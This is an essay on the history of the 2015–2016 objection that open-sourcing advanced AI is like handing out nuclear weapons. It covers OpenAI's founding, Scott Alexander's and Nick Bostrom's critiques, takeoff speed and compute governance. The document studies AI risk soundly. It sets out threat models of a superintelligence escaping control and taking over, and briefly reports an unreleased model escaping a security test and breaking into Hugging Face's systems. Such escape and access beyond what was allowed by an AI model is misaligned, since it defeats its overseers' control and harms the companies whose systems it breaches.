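# The nuclear weapons objection to open-sourcing advanced AI, 2015–2016

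## What OpenAI proposed in December 2015

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit research laboratory, which its founders announced on 11 December 2015. They said they had set it up because artificial intelligence (AI) might one day become far more capable than people, and the world would be safer if everyone had such AI than if one company did. So they promised to give their work away. Critics soon raised the nuclear weapons objection, which is that nobody should give away a technology that dangerous, any more than they would hand everyone nuclear weapons.

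Open-sourcing a program ordinarily means publishing its source code (the instructions that programmers write) under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it. In the dispute over OpenAI, people used the term more loosely to mean sharing more or less whatever the laboratory discovered, including its code, research papers and patents.

### The announcement

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole," without needing to earn a return for investors. Two of the founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, signed the statement. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and took the same post at OpenAI. Sutskever, a machine learning researcher from Google, became research director. The co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon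 Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman, Musk and other donors, including Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, though they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

The founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." This wording appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, a copy of the press release that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, posted on launch day. OpenAI's own page now ends the sentence at "possible." The change may have been made within days of the launch, since Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex six days afterward, also quotes the line without "safely."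 The omission matters a little because "safely" left the founders room to hold something back.

OpenAI's written statement promised less sharing than people later remembered. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code," and would share its patents if it had any. They did not mention trained models. A trained model consists largely of weights, the numbers a program learns from its data, and a laboratory that releases them lets anyone run and alter the system. Most later arguments about openness in AI concern these open weights, which the founders did not distinguish from published research and code.

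Publishing AI research was already common. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. He treats openness as a matter of degree along several dimensions. For instance, a laboratory can publish its safety techniques but keep its source code private, or publish its code but not its plans. OpenAI differed because its founders made openness the point of the organization and, at least in conversation, extended it to AI that would surpass people.

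### The fear of a single owner

The founders were blunter in private emails about whom they had in mind. Many of these emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* presents them in order. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI," after the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb, but with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of nonprofit. A month later he described the mission as building the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest."

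Three days before the launch, Musk and Altman traded drafts of the opening paragraph. Musk wanted to say that OpenAI would spread AI widely so that its power was "not overly concentrated." Altman's version described AI that was not "concentrated in the hands of the few." The published text used neither phrase. It kept the promise of wide distribution but omitted the reason for it.

Google worried them because in 2014 it had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that was openly trying to build general AI. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." Musk was a rival, and DeepMind's founders would hardly have accepted that description. Two months later, answering a question from *The New York Times*, he wrote that the wise course was to make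 sure AI's power was "not controlled by any one company or person," and that he and the others had created OpenAI for this reason.

Musk gave much the same account when he testified in the spring of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported him as saying that Google had had all the money, computers and talent, and that "There was no counterbalance." According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), he asked the court what the opposite of Google would be and answered, "An open-source non-profit." He was by then suing OpenAI for abandoning that plan, and the jury rejected his case (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). His testimony alone would be weak evidence, but on the fear of Google it agrees with what he and Altman were writing at the time.

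### Superintelligence, control and takeoff

Musk had warned publicly about AI well before OpenAI existed. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added, "We need to be super careful with A.I. Potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, 2014). Critics of OpenAI later used the remark against him. The book also supplied much of the vocabulary for the dispute, and three of its ideas come up repeatedly.

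Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest." Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI* repeated this definition when it explained the new laboratory. A machine that outdoes people at science, strategy, persuasion and programming would qualify, but one that only beats everyone at chess would not.

The control problem is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend. Software already fails at this in small ways. Alexander's example is Google Maps, which still occasionally directs somebody off a cliff despite years of work by excellent engineers and testing by tens of millions of users. Google then fixes the program. A superintelligence with the wrong goal might not be fixable, because it could have both a reason to stop people from changing that goal and the means to do so. Bostrom considers roughly two kinds of remedy: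 limiting what the AI can do, for example by keeping it off the internet, and giving it human values so that it doesn't want to do harm.

Bostrom distinguishes the control problem from what he calls the political problem, which is how to get the people or institutions that hold such an AI to use it for the common good. Even a well-meaning laboratory could fail to solve the control problem and build a machine that escapes its control. The political problem would remain even if the machine were perfectly obedient, because a dictator might get it. When OpenAI's founders talked about Google, they were mostly talking about the political problem.

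A hard takeoff is a jump from weak to superhuman AI that happens too fast for people to respond. Slate Star Codex illustrates it with an AI that is as intelligent as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. In a slow takeoff, AI climbs gradually through the human range. Alexander thought this would probably lead to a world with many AIs of roughly equal ability, which people could adjust as they went along. Musk and Altman described a similar world when a journalist asked them to explain their reasoning.

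### The Levy interview

The journalist was Steven Levy, who wrote a well-known history of computer hackers. He spoke to Musk, Altman and Brockman for the online magazine Backchannel. Musk told him that there were two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a small number. "We think probably many is good," he said. He also favored tying AI to individual human will as far as possible. Altman said that AI would develop best if it empowered individuals and was free to everyone, as opposed to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human." He said OpenAI could aim for the former because it had no shareholders to enrich.

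Levy asked whether OpenAI's own work could surpass human intelligence. "I expect that it will," Altman replied, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone," rather than perhaps only by Google. Anyone could adapt whatever the group developed without having to share the result, so a company could build something private on top of it.

Altman went much further here than the written announcement, which spoke of encouraging researchers to publish and of distributing AI as widely as was safe. He said that everyone would get everything, including superhuman AI. He had been more guarded in private, telling Musk in a June email that he expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't." But the critics had only his public statement, and it was reasonable for them to take it literally.

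Levy then raised the obvious problem, using the villain from the *Austin Powers* films as his example: "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?"

Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated quite a bit. Altman compared AIs with people. Most humans are good, he said, so "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements." He thought it much more likely that "many, many AIs" would keep the occasional bad actor in check than that there would be a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. If there were only one such AI, and it went "off the rails" or fell into Dr. Evil's hands with nothing to counteract it, he said, "then we're really in a bad place."

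Levy had asked only about a villain who deliberately uses a working AI. Altman also raised the danger of an AI going wrong by accident, and he proposed the same protection against both, a large number of other AIs. The objection to OpenAI would later take the same two forms. In the accident version, a careless builder loses control of the AI, and in the misuse version, a malicious user directs it.

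In a passage of the interview that Bostrom quotes, Musk said the best defense against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI." If everyone had AI powers, he said, no one person or small group could have "AI superpower." Brockman was more cautious the following March, in a reply he drafted for a fact checker at *Wired*. He wrote that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, but added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

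The founders argued that the safest course was to develop superhuman AI in the open and let everyone have it. They believed that somebody was going to build it, and that if one company or person held it alone, nobody would be able to stop it when it malfunctioned or its owner turned out to be malicious. The well-meaning majority could contain the rest, they reasoned, if many people had AIs of about equal strength.

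### What AI could do at the time

The advanced AI systems in this argument did not exist. In *Fortune*'s report on the launch, *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, Higginbotham (2015) described AI as a technology for self-driving cars, facial recognition and online advertising. Recent progress had come from deep learning, a method in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It worked very well for recognizing objects in pictures, transcribing speech and translating text. Brockman and Sutskever themselves spoke of "impressive but narrow capabilities." MIT Technology Review, reporting from the year's main machine learning conference in Montreal, judged that matching even a toddler's intelligence would take much more than deep learning had so far delivered.

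Nobody at OpenAI claimed to know how long human-level AI would take, and the founders disagreed. In February 2016 Musk complained by email that the field was being slow about "concepts," which did not sound super hard to him. He guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever replied the same morning that machines could not yet learn well from unlabeled data, apply what they had learned on one task to another, or keep learning while in use. "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now," he added. He thought researchers lacked key ideas needed to build human-level AI, and perhaps fast enough computers too.

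The argument over OpenAI's plan in those months was about what a policy of openness would lead to once the research succeeded. Hardly anyone was worried about the image classifiers that the laboratory might publish in 2016. Brockman and Sutskever had invited this argument in the announcement, where they wrote that AI might in the extreme case match people at virtually every intellectual task, and that it was hard to imagine how much damage it could then do "if built or used incorrectly."

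Some of the people who worried most about such damage sounded pleased at first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had been working on the control problem for years. On the day of the launch it published *OpenAI and other news* (2015), which described OpenAI as the biggest news of an eventful month and expressed excitement about its arrival and optimism about the safety research that might follow. In November 2021 the post's author struck out a sentence of that welcome as misleading and added a note. It said that, as far as the author could recall, the real feeling in 2015 had been "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism," and that the post had expressed only the optimism.

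## The objection as its critics stated it

The comparison with weapons appeared within days of the launch. The announcement and the Levy interview set off a long discussion on a web forum where many people worried about AI risk already argued. One commenter wrote that the plan was like giving everybody a nuclear reactor with open-source instructions for making a bomb. Another suggested sarcastically that the way to avoid harm from bioweapons must be to give everyone equal access to them, then admitted that this was not entirely fair.

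A third commenter reasoned that anyone who had such an AI could ask it how to make chemical or biological weapons, or how to break into computer systems. Musk had told Levy that the best defense was to give AI to as many people as possible. The commenter replied that some attacks have no defense, and that where one exists, it usually takes far more resources than the attack. Defenders have to protect every building, because a bomber can look for the one with the fewest guards. Such harms are offense-dominant, meaning they take far fewer resources to cause than to prevent or contain.

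Participants in the forum disagreed on this. One thought that many slightly superhuman AIs would be safer than one, unless a single AI was likely to become far more capable than the rest. Another noted that the founders were not obliged to keep publishing if they later decided it was unwise. A separate objection to the founders' plan did not involve weapons. If giving an AI good values is much harder than making it intelligent, many powerful AIs built at about the same time might not include a single good one. Altman's hope that many AIs would contain the bad ones depends on most of them being good.

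### The Model T bomb

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote popular essays on science and philosophy, stated the objection most fully in a post on Slate Star Codex on 17 December. The post, which drew almost 800 comments, begins with H. G. Wells, who predicted atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*.

Alexander imagines that some powerful people of that period take Wells seriously. They worry that the first nation to get the bomb would be unstoppable in battle and might rule the world, so in 1920 they start a Manhattan Project of their own. They become more alarmed when they learn that a bomb requires uranium, which is rare enough for one country to monopolize. Their physicists then discover a bomb that needs no uranium. Anyone who understands the principles can build it from the engine parts of a Ford Model T, the mass-market car of the time, but unless the builder gets it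 exactly right, it usually goes off on the workbench and destroys the entire hemisphere. The elites declare victory because no country can monopolize the bomb now. They send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

In this story, the elites represent OpenAI's founders, the nation they fear represents Google, and uranium represents whatever might keep advanced AI in a few hands. Real bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make or get, so governments can guard the supply. The elites see this scarcity only as a threat, because it makes a monopoly possible, and forget that it also keeps the bomb away from everyone who would build it badly. Once they have a design that uses only car parts, nobody can control who builds a bomb. Similarly, anyone can copy published software, although running it may still take a lot of hardware.

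The explosion on the workbench stands for the control problem. Someone who makes a mistake with an ordinary bomb ends up with a dud, or perhaps kills himself and his neighbors. Alexander thinks that a mistake with a superintelligence may kill everybody, and that mistakes are what usually happens. Nobody in the story wants to blow anything up, but a few curious and clumsy households are enough to cause an explosion.

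Alexander thought the actual history of nuclear proliferation had gone tolerably well. He wrote that the United States, when it alone had the bomb, mostly failed to press its advantage after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, then let the Russians steal the designs, and that countries from Israel to North Korea now have nuclear weapons and "things are pretty okay." He thought the fatal mistake would have been to respond to the American monopoly by giving every library the plans for extremely unstable super-bombs. So his argument rests on two properties he invented for the Model T bomb rather than on this history. Anyone can make the bomb, and it usually goes wrong. The story is a good guide to AI only if advanced AI has both properties.

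### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander thought Levy's question about Dr. Evil missed the main danger. He wrote that if Dr. Evil used a superintelligent AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory," because somebody would at least have managed to control it. He complained that both Levy and the founders talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence as if it were a microwave.

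Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with a race between two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and she will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he doesn't think about this danger and just wants to finish first. He has an advantage because building an AI is quicker without years of testing. Alexander says Dr. Amoral would win any fair fight, and the hope had always been for an unfair one, in which the best researchers saw the danger and joined Dr. Good.

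Publishing the research puts Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral back on equal terms. Suppose Dr. Good's team works out all the basic principles of AI but holds off building a superintelligence until it has finished testing. If the team has also posted its results online, Dr. Amoral can download them, put them on his supercomputer and switch it on, so Dr. Good's restraint achieves nothing. Alexander warned that openness risks letting "the most careless person in the world" set the pace for everyone.

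He did see a benefit to openness if AI progresses slowly and is easy to control, because it would prevent anyone from using the only powerful AI to dominate everyone else. But he considered how such domination might happen and found none of the possibilities frightening enough to justify the risk of openness. People had once feared that Microsoft would control computing through Windows, and then Apple and Google overtook it. AI might make the rich richer, but software costs almost nothing to copy, and companies already give away very complex programs. The government would probably step in well before a company's power rivaled its own.

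The exception is an AI that could defeat the US military before the government had time to react. Alexander pointed out that this would itself be a hard takeoff, which he thought would make OpenAI's plan useless. He conceded that if the AI somehow stayed obedient throughout, "then we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil," and giving him the research would be a mistake. The misuse version of the objection appears only here in his argument.

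A corporation might still secretly build such an AI and take over the world. Alexander responded, more or less, that Larry Page of Google might not rule worse than existing politicians, and that rule by Google was much better than extinction. This is the weakest part of the essay. A permanent dictatorship would be terrible even if its first ruler were pleasant, and it was the outcome the founders were trying to avoid. Alexander can accept this and still say that extinction is worse. But whether openness is better then depends on how likely each outcome is with and without it, and he gave no estimates.

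Alexander ended his essay by responding to Musk's warning that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes." He wrote, "He's right – so AI probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should." The inference works well against Musk, who had already accepted the premise. But it doesn't explain why nuclear weapons shouldn't be open source, and most readers will assume the reason is that somebody would use one on purpose, even though the essay was about accidents.

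The essay exists in two versions. The Future of Life Institute posted a copy with permission from Slate Star Codex, and that copy seems to preserve the original text, since the first reader comment under the blog post quotes a sentence that now appears only in the copy. In the copy, Alexander says he thinks AI will become superhuman very quickly and be very hard to control without preparation. In the blog post, he now says only that progress might be fast or control difficult. The more cautious wording doesn't weaken his argument much, because even a moderate chance of extinction would outweigh the benefits he describes. The copy also misquotes Musk by leaving out "potentially," so he appears to state as fact that AI is the greater danger.

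### An investor and a philosopher

On 26 December an investor in AI startups asked on his blog whether it would be sensible to open-source nuclear technology, and make it easy for everyone to build a bomb, on the theory that more good people than bad people would have one. This is a fair parody of what Altman had told Levy. The investor thought AI was more dangerous than nuclear technology, because an AI that began improving itself a few hours before its rivals might stay ahead of them forever, and could use its lead to delay or damage them.

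He then argued to the founders that openness was either unnecessary or useless. If AI doesn't take off, competitors will soon catch up with the leader, so there is no lasting monopoly to fear. If it does take off, the first AI wins, and giving everyone the same starting point won't produce a balance of power. The second point is strong, and Alexander made much the same one. The first is less convincing, because a company with more money, computers and customers than anyone else can keep its lead for many years without a takeoff.

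His other reasons were more varied. He worried that publication would put AI in the hands of someone "careless, or worse, nefarious," which covers both Dr. Amoral and Dr. Evil. He believed that intelligence and wisdom tend to go together, so a technology that only the cleverest 1% of people could build would be in safer hands than one the top 20% could build. He trusted the owners of Google and Facebook because they were already rich and had no reason to destroy the world. He also predicted that OpenAI, which backed deep learning and went on to make ChatGPT, would probably back the wrong technology and become irrelevant. That prediction is hard to reconcile with his fear of OpenAI.

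Bostrom stated the objection most briefly in April 2016, when he told *Wired* that if you had a button that could do bad things to the world, you wouldn't want to give it to everyone. A button works only when someone presses it, so the image suggests a machine that follows instructions and a person who decides to do harm. Someone could also press it by mistake, but on the whole the remark fits the misuse version of the objection better.

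Bostrom's paper on openness from the same year has a different emphasis. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term, and that sharing safety techniques and goals was probably good in the long term too. He was more worried about sharing source code and scientific results, which could narrow the gap between competitors around the time advanced AI arrives. A narrower gap would make it more likely that nobody could win the race while using a safety method that "incurs a delay or limits performance."

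This resembles the race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require an especially reckless competitor. In a close enough race, even developers who care about safety may skip tests because the delay could lose them the race.

He also listed ways people might misuse AI, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of dissidents. Developers could withhold dangerous applications, and Bostrom noted that nobody was proposing to open-source the code for autonomous weapons. Basic AI research is harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts, because its purpose is to find general methods that work for many tasks. If a laboratory publishes a better way for machines to learn, people can use it for harmful purposes as well as good ones.

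Critics kept using the comparison long after 2016. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* refers readers to both Alexander and Bostrom for the dangers of openly sharing technology "with extreme destructive potential," a phrase that applies equally to a bomb that might go off by accident and one that someone could use deliberately. In 2023, after Altman asked him to comment on a draft about OpenAI's plans, the head of MIRI replied that equal access to early human-level AI sounded to him like "a nuclear bomb in every household."

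By then Sutskever, an OpenAI founder who had co-signed the 2015 announcement, had changed his mind too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes him as expecting that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise."

### The accident version and the misuse version

These critics reached the same conclusion by two different arguments. The accident version is mainly Alexander's, and its premises are roughly these:

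1. A superintelligent AI will pursue whatever goals it ends up with, and unless its builders take great care, those goals will probably be disastrous for humans. (This requires an unsolved control problem.)
2. AI will go from a level at which people can safely test it to a superhuman level before anyone can correct its mistakes or build a rival strong enough to restrain it. (This requires a hard takeoff.)
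3. Taking care is slow, so a builder who skips it will finish before an equally knowledgeable builder who doesn't.
4. Publishing AI research gives careless builders the same knowledge as careful ones, and some of them have enough computing power to use it.
5. At least one of them will go ahead.

Publishing the research therefore makes it likely that nobody will control the first superintelligence. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being malicious, or on attack being easier than defense.

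The misuse version comes from the forum comments about reactors and bioweapons, and Bostrom's button suggests it as well:

1. The AI does what its user asks. (This requires a control problem that somebody has solved, at least well enough for the purpose.)
2. With its help, one person or a small group could do harm on a scale that would otherwise take a state.
3. Some of the people who would get the AI want to do such harm.
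4. Everyone else, using the same AI, could not prevent or contain the harm at a tolerable cost. (This requires an attacker's advantage.)
5. Publishing the AI gives it to malicious people who would not otherwise have had it in time.

It follows that publishing the AI makes a catastrophic attack likely. The argument doesn't require a hard takeoff. It could apply to an AI that was well below human level in most respects but very good at designing viruses.

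The misuse version doesn't depend on AI either. Bostrom later gave the example, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, of do-it-yourself biology tools that let anybody with basic training kill millions of people. These tools would be as easy to get as Alexander's car parts, but they would work properly, and the deaths would be intentional.

The two arguments make nearly opposite assumptions. The accident version assumes that the AI doesn't do what its builder wants, and the misuse version assumes that it does. A critic can still believe both by applying them to different systems. For example, people might be able to direct one decade's AIs well enough to commit crimes with them, but be unable to direct the next decade's at all. The critic then needs separate evidence for each argument, because proof that AI is easy to control would refute the accident version and strengthen the misuse version.

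Both arguments depend largely on how many groups have access to the technology. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, through carelessness or malice, and that the groups act independently. With five groups, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 5%. With a hundred it is about 63%, and with a thousand it is nearly certain. Altman's reply that most people are good doesn't address this calculation, which already assumes that, on average, 99 groups in 100 do no harm. His argument therefore depends on his other point, that the harmless majority can stop the rest.

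The founders' plan to rely on many AIs therefore answers the misuse version only if those AIs make defense practical. It answers the accident version only if other AIs of similar strength exist when the first one goes wrong, which is impossible if that AI is already far ahead of all the others. This is why Alexander emphasized the speed of takeoff so heavily.

### How fast AI would take off

Alexander defined a hard takeoff as a "subjective discontinuity in the function mapping AI research progress to intelligence," and measured intelligence by the ability to get things done. In a hard takeoff, researchers make steady progress until an ordinary step forward produces an enormous jump in what the machine can do. He gave two main reasons to expect a hard takeoff.

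The first was evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Alexander proposed an imaginary scale of animal intelligence on which a nematode worm scores 1, a cow 90, a chimpanzee 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and a modern human 100. Nearly all the differences that matter in practice fall within the last tenth of a point. An AI climbing this scale at a constant speed would seem unimpressive for a long time, then pass through the whole human range almost at once.

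His second reason was that human intelligence seems to have mundane limits, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal. Computers don't have this constraint. Once researchers had the few principles needed for a cow's mind, he suggested, they might reach the human level by setting the number of simulated neurons to a hundred billion, and superintelligence by increasing that number tenfold.

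In an aside, Alexander drew an analogy with vehicles, saying that it took people from ancient Mesopotamia until the nineteenth century to make one as fast as a human, and only four more years to make one twice as fast.

The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because human brains changed little between the later spears and the atomic bomb. People got from one to the other mostly by accumulating knowledge and passing it on, which took many people thousands of years. This suggests that raw intelligence isn't enough to gain power suddenly. A superintelligence might accumulate knowledge much faster than humans did, but it would still have to run experiments and build things. The argument about brain size is better, because AI developers did make a lot of progress by training larger networks, although they also needed new methods and years of work.

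In the blog version of Alexander's hard takeoff example, the cow-level AI of 1 January has by 1 February also proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. (In the Future of Life Institute's copy, it instead solves P = NP, a famous question about which problems computers can solve quickly.) Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released an actual proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

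AI did reach that level, but it took much longer than a month. Slate Star Codex, in the earlier wording, described the cow-level AI as one that could identify certain objects in pictures and navigate a complex environment. Programs could already identify certain objects in pictures in 2015. If that counts as the starting point, the progress took about eleven years and had many intermediate stages. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could hold a conversation. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model performed at the level of a gold medalist in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students. The Riemann proof followed sixteen months later.

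This is good evidence against the takeoff that Alexander described. AI crossed a large part of the human range in mathematics over several years, in public, while people were using it and companies were correcting its faults. People were also still involved at the end. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). One AI did not leave all the others behind, either. OpenAI had published full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems the month before. In that respect, 2026 looks more like the world Musk and Altman expected, with several AIs of comparable strength, although a few companies own the strongest of them.

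But the evidence doesn't rule out a hard takeoff later. The January-to-February jump was an illustration, and the accident version doesn't depend on where the jump begins. It could start from the AI of 2026 instead of a cow. Sixteen months is also a short time to go from the level of gifted teenagers to a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. This fits Alexander's suggestion that the human range is narrow, even though he was wrong about how quickly AI would cross it. And mathematics may be a poor guide to other work, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for anything to happen in the physical world. The AI in Alexander's example had also started building a ring around the sun, and nothing like that has happened.

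Slow progress helps with the control problem only if people use the time to find faults in weaker systems and fix them before building stronger ones. Alexander thought a hard takeoff would make this kind of testing impossible. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could investigate afterward, which would be impossible in the Model T story because nobody survives.

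If AI keeps improving gradually, the second premise of the accident version fails, and an AI that escapes control will probably face other AIs that are about as capable. Whether they could stop it depends on how much easier it is to do damage than to prevent it. The misuse version also depends on this.

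## How far AI resembles a nuclear weapon

People kept comparing AI with nuclear technology after 2016. OpenAI founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did so in 2023 when they proposed an international body to oversee superintelligence, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. She points out that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps to know why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

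Alexander, a critic of OpenAI, concluded that AI should be no more open than nuclear weapons. That follows only if the reasons for guarding nuclear weapons also apply to AI. Only some of them do, but in a few respects giving away AI would be worse than giving away nuclear weapons.

### The scarce ingredient

The hardest part of making the first atomic bombs was getting the material. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which the simplest bomb requires, and it is chemically identical to the rest. Separating the two took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while all the scientific work took 8% (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). A rival given the science for free would have saved more than that 8%, since the Americans paid for several separation methods at once to be sure that one worked. But the rival would still have needed the factories and a government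 to pay for them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) credits this difficulty, and the visibility of the large plants, for the success of efforts to limit the spread of the bomb. In the novel that Slate Star Codex quotes, Wells imagined a man carrying enough atomic energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. Only states have nuclear weapons, in large part because the weapons need uranium. Alexander stipulates that his Model T bomb needs none, so his story isn't evidence that AI lacks a scarce ingredient.

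Adding zeros to the number of simulated neurons, Alexander's route to superintelligence, turned out to be the expensive part, though it was natural to assume otherwise in 2015. Companies now train their best models on tens of thousands of specialized chips. Alexander conceded the point in 2026 in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, writing that he and others had objected to OpenAI's plan before they knew about computing power, training or scaling. They had imagined algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had a model "could be their own frontier lab."

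In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI to enriching uranium. Data corresponds to natural uranium, chips to the enrichment plant, and the trained model to bomb-grade material. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments may be able to track where they go. But chips are harder for border inspectors to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive.

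The comparison with enrichment fails once training is finished, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (weight) for each token of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computing as using it to write 30 billion answers of a thousand tokens each, and an attacker might need only a few thousand. Even a large model fits on a modest number of chips, which anyone can rent by the hour.

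A group that could never train such a model can therefore use one that somebody else releases. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3. Even skeptics rated it "pretty much on par" with the best publicly available models of early 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Sastry and colleagues found no obvious nuclear parallel to such a release. They note that would-be nuclear powers have often had bomb design information and still failed to build a bomb. Publishing a paper on AI is a bit like publishing a bomb design, since the reader still has to do the expensive part, while publishing the weights is more like handing out enriched uranium that people could copy.

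The cost of training weakens the accident version of the objection but doesn't refute it. Alexander always assumed that Dr. Amoral, his careless builder, had a supercomputer, but the cost limits how many people could be in that position. Perhaps a few dozen companies and governments could train a frontier model, rather than every household in the world, and published research mostly affects the race among them. A single careless builder could still cause an accident. If somebody released a model capable of escaping control, anyone who ran it carelessly could cause one too.

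The misuse version of the objection remains almost as strong if the weights are open, because a malicious user doesn't need to train the model. He may want to retrain it slightly, but that is inexpensive. Alexander points out that even if the creator has trained a model not to hack, anyone can download the weights and retrain it to hack. An attack may still require scarce materials, though this is a bigger obstacle to making a biological weapon than to breaking into a computer.

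Nobody knows how long chips will remain a bottleneck. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but as Ord notes, low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control it forever. Small teams then built working centrifuges with fairly minor changes to existing engineering, and the centrifuges separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods. AI developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists small models, hidden models and decentralized computing as other developments that make AI harder to control. Even with centrifuges, however, private individuals could not make a bomb, because only a state could build and run the thousands of centrifuges needed.

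### Releases that nobody can undo

Governments can guard nuclear weapons, count them and take them apart. South Africa dismantled the few it had built, and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory. A model's weights are a file, so each copy works as well as the original, and its owner can use it any number of times. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats the speed at which AI can spread as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. A developer who learns after releasing a model that it can help with something terrible cannot get it back.

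This problem comes from open weights, not from AI in general. A company that keeps the model on its own computers and sells access can cut off a suspicious customer, correct a fault or switch the model off. A developer that releases the weights gives up all of these options. This strengthens both versions of the objection, because malicious users can keep using the model for as long as it remains useful, and the developer cannot fix every copy of a faulty model.

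An open release can't be undone, which makes a mistaken one dangerous but also means that nobody can take the model away from its legitimate users. Alexander's 2026 essay describes open weights as the only way for users to truly own an AI, and he worries about a future in which people depend on companies for it like serfs. The founders of OpenAI feared a single owner, and an owner who can switch off everyone's AI has a lot of power over them, so an irreversible release is valuable as protection against tyranny.

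### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Published science is also hard to take back, and nuclear physicists argued about this before anyone had a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, while living in Britain. In such a reaction, each atomic event sets off more than one other, so a tiny amount of energy can grow into an explosion. He took out a secret patent on the idea the following year, and Ord says he transferred it to the British Navy to keep it secret. Katja Grace, who investigated Szilard's efforts for MIRI, wasn't sure whether he meant to hide the idea or to interest the military in it. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes her findings, says the patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military.

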